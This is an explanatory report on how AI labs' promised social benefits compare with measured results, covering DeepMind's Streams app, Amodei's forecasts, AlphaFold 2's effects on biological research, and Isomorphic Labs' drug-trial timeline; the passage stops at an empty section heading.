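# AI labs' promised social benefits and what was delivered

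## What was promised, and how a promise can be checked

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, partly justify their work by promising benefits to people outside the labs, such as new medicines, safer hospitals, lower energy use and better weather forecasts. A benefit claim is a lab's public statement that its system produces or will produce such a benefit. Some of these claims are now old enough to check.

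In *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016), the Royal Free London hospital trust announced Streams, a phone app built with the AI company DeepMind. The trust forecast "an immediate improvement" in safety and outcomes for patients with acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) found no abrupt change in how many patients' kidneys recovered once the app was in use. The share of AKI cases that staff failed to recognise did fall, from 12.4 to 3.3 percent.

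### Benefit as a stated purpose

Claims like the one about Streams are close to the reasons the labs give for existing. After DeepMind joined Google in 2014, its co-founder Demis Hassabis compared the company to the Apollo Programme and, IBTimes UK reported, said its primary mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman announced the hospital partnership in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* (2016), where he wrote that DeepMind "was set up to help solve some of society's toughest challenges". In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that the mission since the founding had been to answer the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In all of these versions, the general technology comes first and the particular benefits follow from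 it.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to a mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Charter also states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine annual tax filings, the last of which dropped every reference to safety, but the promise of benefit has stayed. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI also speaks of distributing the benefits "as widely as possible".

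Neither company attached quantities to these statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave numbers for his own forecast in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His central forecast is that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years' worth of human progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

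Amodei bases his argument for the speed-up on an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei infers that a shortage of ingenuity limits discovery, and that far more ingenuity could raise the rate at least tenfold. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

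For the stage after discovery, getting treatments through trials, Amodei relies on the observation that very effective drugs win approval quickly, and he cites the nine months that the COVID-19 vaccines took. That is a favourable case, because the pandemic gave the trials money, volunteers and fast-rising infections.

From this reasoning he draws a list of more specific forecasts.

| Area | Forecast for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Amodei's own qualification |
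|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95 percent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Doubling, to about 150 years | Probably needs reliable biological markers of ageing |
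| Mental illness | Cure or prevention of most of it | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
| Health in the poorest countries | Perhaps half of AI-driven health benefits arrive | Requires a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and politics |
| Growth in developing countries | 20 percent a year | A "dream scenario" |

Amodei describes these as guesses and says the list of medical advances isn't based on a rigorous methodology. He also explains that Anthropic had said little about benefits until then partly because AI companies that dwell on them "can come off like propagandists".

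### The steps from claim to effect

An announcement usually reports a technical result. Before that result has a social effect, the lab has to release the system, people have to adopt it, their decisions have to change, those decisions have to change outcomes, and all this has to happen on a large enough scale. Each step depends on conditions that may never have been tested. The OECD and the Islamic Development Bank call such conditions "assumptions" in their *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024).

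An invented case shows how much of a promised benefit can be lost before delivery. Suppose a country has a million small cassava farms, each losing one tonne a year to a leaf disease. A lab builds a phone app that recognises the disease from a photograph. It estimates that 600,000 farms have a phone that can run the app and that early warning would halve each farm's loss, so it promises to save 300,000 tonnes a year within three years.

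The technical result is good: the app recognises the disease in 90 percent of the lab's test photographs. On real farms, with cheap cameras and poor light, the figure is 80 percent. Then comes release. The lab publishes the app in one language only, which puts it within reach of 400,000 farms instead of 600,000. (Other systems fail here more completely, because the lab never turns the research into a product at all.)

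Half of those farmers, 200,000, adopt the app and keep using it through the season. Many promising tools stall at this stage. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, compares AI with earlier "next big" technologies such as classroom laptops and improved cookstoves. It lists poor connectivity, low trust and limited digital skills among the obstacles for AI.

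With 80 percent recognition, 160,000 of the 200,000 users receive a correct warning. Only half of them, 80,000, uproot the diseased plants, while the rest distrust the warning or cannot afford the loss. People can therefore use a tool heavily without changing their behaviour. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* gives the example of students who spend long hours on a tutoring app without learning.

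On the 80,000 farms that act, the yearly loss falls from one tonne to half a tonne, saving 40,000 tonnes in all. Even a correct decision can fail to change an outcome if it comes too late. Connell and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for their result, since emergency patients' kidneys may have been damaged well before a blood test reveals it. The last step is scale, and the country saves 40,000 tonnes of the promised 300,000. Signing up more farms may not increase the savings in proportion, because the first users are often the people a tool suits best.

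An output is what the system itself produces, such as a predicted structure, an alert or a forecast. An outcome is a change in something people care about, such as survival, energy used or crops saved. The lab in the example could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy and 200,000 regular users, neither of which is an outcome.

Evaluators of AI in poor countries use a similar ladder, which the Agency Fund first developed and J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* sets out. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes its four levels as model performance, use of the product, changes in users' behaviour, and impact at scale. J-PAL advises funders not to ask for impact evaluations too early. That is sensible for a young tool whose makers are still finding out whether anyone wants it. It is less of an excuse for a lab that has already announced how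 much it will deliver and by when, because the lab set the deadline itself.

### What the system caused

Some of the 40,000 tonnes would have survived without the app. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system, including the best available alternative. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from a group that the system did not reach, as the UK government's *Test and Learn* guidance describes.

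Say that comparable farms in districts without the app also did better, losing 0.8 tonnes instead of 1.0, because the government had handed out disease-resistant cuttings. Difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, then gives the app's effect per farm:

(1.0 − 0.5) − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.3 tonnes

Across 80,000 farms, that comes to 24,000 tonnes. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the app. If the more careful farmers were the ones who took up the app, that assumption fails and the estimate of 0.3 is too high. The app also looks better when compared with farms that had no help than with farms that had a good printed guide, which may be the realistic alternative.

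Attribution is the share of an observed change that the system caused. In the example it is 24,000 out of 40,000, or 60 percent. The OECD/IsDB glossary states explicitly that attribution does not require the system to be the only cause. The glossary also defines a related term, additionality. A result is additional if it is larger, better or sooner than it would otherwise have been. Timing matters a great deal for science. If AI brings forward by three years a discovery that other methods would have made anyway, its contribution is three years of the discovery's benefits.

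A system's benefit is also harder to check when it is introduced alongside other changes. Connell and colleagues evaluated the app together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, and the detection rule was an algorithm that NHS England had already told hospitals to install. If patients had recovered faster, it would still have been unclear how much credit AI deserved.

The realisation ratio is measured benefit divided by promised benefit, in the same units and by the promised date. For the cassava app it is 24,000 / 300,000, or 8 percent. Leaving out the comparison group would raise it to 13 percent. American energy-efficiency programmes have long used a similar measure, the gross realisation rate. *Savings Definitions and EM&V Components*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), defines it as the savings that an independent evaluator finds divided by the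 savings that the programme's managers claimed. NREL treats net savings, the part attributable to the programme, as a separate figure. A programme can therefore have a high gross rate even if it paid people for things they would have bought anyway.

### Which claims allow a score

Benefit claims come in three kinds. A measured result is something that has already happened, reported with a number and the method used to get it, like the fall in unrecognised kidney cases. A dated forecast gives a quantity and a deadline, like the cassava promise. An open-ended aspiration is a hoped-for benefit with no quantity or deadline, like the mission statements of DeepMind and OpenAI.

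Only measured results and dated forecasts can be scored, because only they can turn out to be wrong. An evaluator can repeat the measurement behind a result, or wait until a forecast's date and divide what was delivered by what the lab promised. OpenAI's aspiration to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity can't be scored, because it has no deadline and the Charter doesn't define how much benefit, to how many people, would be enough. British civil servants face the same problem with policy goals, and HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the government's evaluation manual, recommends objectives that are, among other things, specific, measurable and time-bound. Aspirations may still be sincere, and they may guide what a company does. But scoring puts labs that give numbers at a disadvantage to those that stay vague, because only labs that give numbers can get a bad mark.

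Amodei's forecasts fall between the second kind and the third. They have a time limit, but it starts when powerful AI arrives, and he proposes no test for deciding when that has happened. Nobody records "years of progress" either, and checking it would require knowing what biologists would have achieved over the next century without AI. The lifespan forecast is hard to check for a different reason. Nobody could reach 150 within ten years of a new treatment, so any early assessment would have to rely on a substitute such as biological markers of ageing.

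The promise about cancer comes closest to one that can be scored. It specifies a 95 percent reduction in death rates within a decade, and Amodei notes that these rates have already been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would drop by about 18 percent in ten years without powerful AI, so an evaluator would have to subtract that much before crediting AI with the rest. Even a century at that pace would lower death rates by only about 87 percent, less than the promised reduction.

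### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a protein database, a hospital app or a weather model. A lab can often answer the first two from its own records, but the other three usually require data on patients, harvests or electricity use that someone else holds.

1. Did the lab deliver the output? The evidence is a working system that performs outside the lab's own tests.
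2. Do people use it? Downloads and sign-ups are weak evidence. Repeated use by the people whom the promise named is better.
3. Did outcomes improve? This needs a measurement from before the system arrived as well as one from after.
4. Did AI cause the improvement? This needs a counterfactual, and some way of separating the AI from whatever came with it.
5. Did the benefit reach the promised scale? The realisation ratio answers this one, provided that the lab named a quantity and a date.

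## Protein structure prediction and its effect on biological research

AlphaFold 2 is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind demonstrated it in a blind test in November 2020 and began publishing its predictions for free in July 2021. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists record which proteins they study in public databases, which has let economists trace the system's effects on research in unusual detail.

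### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred of them, which are small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell and which other molecules can attach to it. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a chemist who knows the shape has a better chance of designing a molecule that fits.

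A protein's amino acid sequence is easy to get because it follows directly from DNA, but its shape is much harder to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from the way the rays scatter. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that one structure costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Researchers have solved about 130,000 different structures by experiment since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

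The protein folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. A computer can't try every possible shape. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

AlphaFold 2 avoids this search by using evidence from evolution. It first finds related sequences in other organisms and aligns them. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably sit close to each other in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. A neural network combines many such clues into estimates of distances and angles and refines them into a full structure. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained the network on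 about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind also trained it on its own most confident predictions for proteins with no known structure. AlphaFold 2 depends on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited the results of more than four decades of experiments.

Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. A score above 90 usually means the position is very accurate, a score above 70 means the backbone is reliable, and a score below 50 often means that stretch of the protein has no fixed shape. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), who estimated that 10 percent of the "very confidently" placed amino acids were in the wrong position. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a single default shape, although many proteins switch between several shapes as they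 work or change shape when a drug binds to them.

### The blind test and the free database

Since 1994, computational biologists have held a test called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. The organisers then compare each prediction with the experimental structure. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures, roughly, the share of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. Assessors have long treated a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experimental result.

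At CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100 up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said the problem was "in some sense" solved. The results were unusually good evidence for a lab's technical claim, since outsiders did the scoring and nobody at DeepMind could have seen the answers in advance.

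In July 2021 DeepMind released the code. Together with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, it opened a free database with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. Another 560,000 followed in December. In July 2022 the database grew to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all known proteins.

Researchers adopted AlphaFold quickly. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5 percent of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's own account of the first five years, reports more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. DeepMind clearly delivered the tool, and the researchers it was meant for are using it.

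### What the prediction was supposed to change

The most quoted forecast came from outside the lab. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist who helped to assess the 2020 entries, said that AlphaFold 2 would change medicine, research and bioengineering, and added, "It will change everything." The journal Nature put the phrase in its headline. When the database expanded in 2022, Hassabis said more cautiously that it could "open up completely new avenues of scientific discovery". Neither man gave a quantity or a date, so nobody can calculate a realisation ratio, but we can still check whether research and medicine changed, and in which direction.

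Hassabis and colleagues also write that the 200 million predictions achieved what would have taken "hundreds of millions of years" by experiment. The figure appears to be the number of proteins multiplied by the year or more that one experiment often takes. The comparison is unrealistic because, without the predictions, no one would have run 200 million separate experiments.

For many proteins, biologists also already had a cheaper alternative. Hill and Stein examined SwissProt, an expert-maintained list of about 570,000 biologically important proteins. Before AlphaFold 2, only 8 percent had an experimental structure, but 40 percent had a close relative with one. Older software could often build a usable model from such a relative at almost no cost. AlphaFold 2 added the most for proteins without such a relative.

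### Experiments continued

So far there is no sign that predictions are replacing experiments, which would save laboratories a great deal of money and time. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate after the July 2021 release was the same as before or slightly higher. Laboratories were also starting new projects, since more than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period came from data collected after the release.

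Hill and Stein tested whether researchers had kept up the pace but moved to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. They looked up the confidence score for each protein that laboratories went on to solve. The average fell by one point, which is tiny compared with the usual spread of more than ten points. They also cite a working paper by Jerry Qian (2026), *AI in the Lab*, which found that within narrow classes of proteins, researchers did move away from those with average scores above 90.

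Hill and Stein consider two explanations for the steady pace of experimental work on protein structures. Specialists, many of them tenured, may prefer to keep doing the work they were trained for even if it has become less useful. Or the experiments may still provide information that predictions lack, such as the shape of a protein with a drug attached. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

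Researchers did change how they do the experiments. A common shortcut in X-ray crystallography, called molecular replacement, starts from the known shape of a similar protein and adjusts it until it fits the new data. Before 2021, this worked only if someone had already determined the structure of a similar protein. Now a prediction can serve as the starting shape. Among X-ray structures of proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share solved with molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the starting shapes that researchers reported for proteins without a close relative came from AlphaFold 2. The timing and the reported starting shapes are strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 caused this change. Counts of deposited structures don't measure how many months of work it saves.

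### More structures of familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans estimate a 41 percent rise in deposits, which seems to contradict a steady total. AlphaFold 2 predicts some proteins better than others, so they calculated the coverage of each of 530,495 proteins, meaning the share of the chain that AlphaFold 2 predicts with a confidence score of at least 70. They then compared how deposits changed after 2021 for proteins with high and low coverage. They adjusted for features that might have caused deposits for the two groups to change differently anyway, including length, earlier publications and links to disease.

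Moving from no coverage to full coverage raised total deposits by 41 percent. It raised follow-up deposits, meaning further structures of a protein that already had one, by 64 percent.

These figures compare proteins with one another, and the field's total output may have grown much less. In the raw counts, deposits rose most among the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to other changes, such as the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and works well for large ones that AlphaFold 2 tends to predict less accurately. The comparison between zero and complete coverage is also partly hypothetical, since the average protein has 87 percent coverage and very few have none. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage, the difference is 14 percent for all deposits and 21 percent for follow-ups.

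The extra work mostly supplied what AlphaFold 2 leaves out. Structures showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41 percent for fully covered proteins, and structures with a biologically relevant small molecule attached rose by 22 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and the estimate is a fall of 31 percent, which Mohnen and Gans treat with caution. They also found a decline when they repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in 2016, so part of the fall began before AlphaFold 2 existed.

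They also found 62 percent fewer structures with a novel fold, an overall shape that nobody had deposited before. Later AI systems will learn from the structures that laboratories choose to solve. If the current system draws laboratories towards proteins it already predicts well, later systems will have less data on other proteins.

Sun and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They sorted proteins into groups with similar sequences and counted a project as novel if its protein came from a group in which no structure had been solved. The share of novel projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points higher than the old trend predicted. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold 2 and in proteins whose structures it predicts with high confidence.

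The findings partly fit together, because the share of structures that are novel can stop falling even if the number of first structures has not risen. But they do conflict over well-predicted proteins, where Sun and colleagues find the recovery in novelty and Mohnen and Gans find the decline, and each result has a weakness.

Sun and colleagues assume that the earlier fall would have continued in a straight line, and they can't rule out an effect from laboratories reopening after the pandemic. Mohnen and Gans have to separate the effect of AlphaFold 2 from that of better microscopy, which helped with the same poorly predicted proteins they use as a comparison. They adjust for a protein's length and whether it sits in a cell membrane. They also adjust for earlier microscopy work on the same protein, but this doesn't help with first structures, because an unsolved protein has no such history.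 It is therefore still unclear whether AlphaFold 2 has widened or narrowed the range of proteins that laboratories solve.

### Users compared with everyone else

Another way to measure the effect is to follow the tool's users. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) did this in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. Google DeepMind supported the work. According to the Lab's accompanying web page, also titled *AI in Science*, the Lab kept full control of the methodology, analysis and report.

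Ampudia Vicente and Richardson assembled nearly 5 million publications, along with patents, clinical articles and deposited structures. They identified AlphaFold 2 users by their citations, matched them with other structural biologists on publication history, discipline, location and COVID-19 research, and compared how the groups changed over time. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more protein structures than the baseline group. Their structures were also more unusual by several measures, but often had lower resolution, possibly because the proteins were harder to solve.

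Researchers who adopt AlphaFold 2 may differ from those who don't, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Difference-in-differences removes any advantage that users always had, but not one that appears when they adopt the tool. A laboratory that wins a large grant may hire new people, try AlphaFold 2 and solve more structures, all in the same year. Defining users by citation adds a complication, because researchers who publish a structure have an occasion to cite AlphaFold 2, while equally keen users with nothing to publish are not counted. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that users may be more innovative or better resourced even after matching.

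A second comparison, with researchers who took up other new methods in structural biology, answers part of this objection, because those researchers were presumably ambitious and well equipped too. AlphaFold 2 users submitted more structures than these groups on almost every measure, so some of the difference may be due to the tool. The full 45 to 49 percent is better read as an upper estimate, and it can't be applied to the whole field, where the total hardly changed.

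### Research on little-known proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures never solve one themselves. To see how AlphaFold 2 affected these researchers, Hill and Stein divided 546,646 SwissProt proteins into two groups. Predictions added little for the 43,855 proteins that already had an experimental structure, but a great deal for the other 502,791, so any effect should appear as a difference between the groups after July 2021.

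At the start, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of paper counts, and the two rates had been similar before 2021. They left out papers about structures themselves. After the release, research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the solved group. The estimates for 2024 alone reach 35 to 40 percent.

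One study in their data shows how this can happen. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein that no one had solved or connected with reproduction. This structure led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea. The laboratory had a new result about an unsolved protein without first solving its structure. This also explains how papers about unsolved proteins can increase even though Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures of them.

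The word "relative" is important in the main result. The number of papers recorded per protein actually fell after 2021 in both groups, probably in large part because SwissProt's curators take time to add new ones. On the simplest count the fall was about 39 percent for solved proteins and 29 percent for unsolved ones, and the lowest of the three estimates comes from the ratio of what remained:

0.71 / 0.61 ≈ 1.16

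A ratio like this can rise because biologists did more research or because they switched from one group of proteins to the other. If they only switched, the net gain is the value of studying neglected proteins minus the value of the work they gave up. The result is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 changed which proteins biologists studied, and weaker evidence that it increased the total amount of research.

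Hill and Stein checked whether some other event around 2021 could have caused the rise. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold 2 about 50 percent more often than papers about solved ones, which fits their explanation. But only about 2 percent of all the papers cited it, far too few to explain a rise of 16 percent or more unless many researchers used the predictions without citing them, which Hill and Stein think possible.

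Sun and colleagues found a similar change in a separate collection of papers. They used a language model to identify biomedical papers that probably relied on structural information and compared them with papers that did not. By 2025, the share of the first group dealing with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison group. The two results come from different datasets and comparison groups, so their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence.

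The studies' main figures are easier to reconcile once each has its comparison beside it.

| Study | Result | Compared with | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Almost no change | The same field before July 2021 | Experimental structures |
| Mohnen and Gans | Up 41 percent | Proteins with no usable prediction | Experimental structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Up 4.4 percentage points | The earlier downward trend | Share of projects on novel proteins |
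| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Up 45 to 49 percent | Other structural biologists | Structures submitted by users |
| Hill and Stein | Up 16 to 25 percent | Proteins that already had a structure | Papers on other topics than structure |

### Early drug research

Lupas had put medicine first in his list. New drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to reach patients, so Hill and Stein looked at one of the earliest steps, in which researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They compared the same two groups of proteins using ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, mostly from published papers. Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in testing towards the proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 had newly revealed.

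The central estimate is a rise of 2 percent, but the statistical uncertainty runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, so the effect could be as large as the one on basic research. Drug companies also keep much of their testing private, which the data may miss. The data do show that no large public rush towards the new proteins had begun by 2024.

Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for medicine, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. They think it more likely that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it needs reason to believe that the protein plays a part in a disease, and this takes long experiments in cells and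 animals. Some of that work may be under way, since the number of papers linking previously unsolved proteins to disease rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, is a separate test of the medical promise.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found mixed results for applied work. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in a clinical article, but there was no significant link for individual researchers or laboratories. In that comparison, only a group of protein-prediction methods that did not use AI showed a positive link. Patents cited AlphaFold-linked work more often at every level, by 23 percent for researchers and 37 percent for papers. So far, only 267 clinical articles and 100 patents cite papers that build directly on AlphaFold 2. A citation in a clinical article also shows only that someone found the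 work relevant, not that it improved patients' health.

### DeepMind's account after five years

Hassabis and colleagues published their anniversary post on 25 November 2025, the same date as the Innovation Growth Lab's report. They describe the report as an independent analysis and cite four of its findings: users submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures, those structures are more likely to be unlike known ones, linked research is twice as likely to receive clinical citations, and it is significantly more likely to be cited in patents.

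Each of these claims has a basis in the report, but the post selects favourably. It gives the doubling of clinical citations for papers but omits that the report found no such link for researchers and laboratories. It also omits the modest gains in ordinary productivity, 2.5 percent more publications for individual researchers and 5.1 percent for laboratories. It describes researchers who use AlphaFold 2 as seeing "an increase", which sounds like an effect of the tool, and doesn't mention that users may have differed from other scientists to begin with. In the report's executive summary, the 45 to 49 percent refers to structure submissions in general and novelty is a separate finding, but the post merges the two. The post also doesn't disclose that Google DeepMind supported the analysis.

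Hassabis and colleagues also write in the post that over 30 percent of AlphaFold-related research aims at understanding disease. They give no comparison, and much of biology has that aim with or without AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were not significantly more focused on disease than the baseline, although researchers who built on it were 9.3 percent more likely to produce disease-related work.

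DeepMind could not have included the less favourable results of Hill and Stein or of Mohnen and Gans, which came out later, in April and June 2026. However, its post cites the Lab's report, so DeepMind could have included the findings it omitted from that report.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* described where its members had gone. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to different projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier, according to a DeepMind spokesperson. The database and the prediction server stayed online. Google announced that Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become chief scientist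 of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

Moult was not surprised by the break-up. He said DeepMind had picked protein folding because success would be clear to measure, and that the company had succeeded by that measure. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard whose group did some of the earlier work that AlphaFold built on, said she would also have stopped once the work was done.

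Both were talking about the task that CASP measures. Moult said other problems remain, such as predicting how a protein changes shape while it works and how other molecules bind to it. These problems matter directly for drug design, where the public data show no detectable change so far. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor, does predict how proteins interact with other molecules. DeepMind released its code and made the trained model available to academic researchers, and independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions. Moult doubted that the break-up would slow this outside work or make AlphaFold much less useful.

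## New medicines from protein structure prediction

Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build a drug-design business on AlphaFold, with Hassabis as chief executive. Public data on early drug testing show no detectable effect of AlphaFold so far, though the company's private work could be well ahead of what those data show. Hassabis also gave a date for the company's first trials, so that part of the promise can be checked.

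### The date of the first trial

At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Hassabis said Isomorphic would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, adding, "That's the plan." Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) also reported that the company was trying to shorten drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". In July, Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, told Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, that the next big milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings" and that the company was "getting very close".

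No clinical trial had begun by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Hassabis said he expected the first ones by the end of 2026, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described as a delay. But in May, when the company raised $2.1 billion, Quartz reported that Hassabis had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, the laboratory and animal tests that come before tests on people.

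The remark may have been a slip, since "clinical" and "pre-clinical" differ only by a prefix. If so, Isomorphic has more or less kept its promise, because it has begun pre-clinical work. But the correction came sixteen months after the remark, and in the meantime Murdoch had described human trials as close and Hassabis had given a new date for clinical trials. It seems more likely that the company expected to test drugs on people sooner than it could.

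In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion of investment. It described its pre-clinical results as "setting the stage for clinical entry" and its first programmes as moving "towards clinical trials", but gave no date. The company also did not include the results in the announcement or say which drug would be tested first, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out. It has raised more than $7.7 billion in total, and pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) put its estimated value at $50 billion. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a first dose in a person.

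Read literally, Hassabis's 2025 forecast was not met at all. The deadline for the second forecast is 31 December 2026. A first dose would be only a milestone, because most drugs that get that far never reach the market.

### The stages of drug development

A drug's target is the protein it acts on. *The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives typical times and costs for each stage of developing a drug.

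| Stage | What researchers do | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identification | Find what drives the disease and confirm that changing it would help | 3 months to 3 years | $1 million |
| Screening | Test millions of compounds for an effect on the target | 12 to 18 months | $3 million |
| Hit to lead | Improve the compounds that had an effect | 12 to 18 months | $3 million |
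| Lead optimisation | Refine the best compound for safety, effectiveness and stability | 2 to 4 years | $5 million to $10 million |
| Pre-clinical testing | Test the compound in the laboratory and in animals | 1 to 3 years | $10 million to $20 million |
| Clinical trials | Test the drug in people | Up to 10 years | $1 billion to $2 billion |

The stages before clinical trials take 5 to 13 years in total but cost only $22 million to $37 million. Trials have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Miles Congreve, Isomorphic's chief scientific officer, told Garfinkle that at least 90 percent of drugs have historically failed in trials.

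Structure prediction helps most near the start of drug discovery. Henderson's *AlphaFold in drug discovery* says that a predicted structure can show researchers whether a little-studied protein has a pocket that a drug might fit, before they commit much money to it. Predictions are less reliable in lead optimisation, where chemists need the exact arrangement of atoms inside the pocket. AlphaFold 2 does not model the drug, and AlphaFold 3, which does, performs poorly when the protein has to move a lot to fit it.

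Isomorphic Labs designed its own system, the Drug Design Engine, to address this weakness. In February 2026 the company reported that the engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark. On the structures least like the training data, the engine placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The gap was smaller for more familiar structures. The engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, so chemists can make and test fewer molecules.

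The company ran these tests itself, but they address lead optimisation, which is usually the longest stage before trials. A model that chemists could trust at that stage might save years.

### What faster discovery would change

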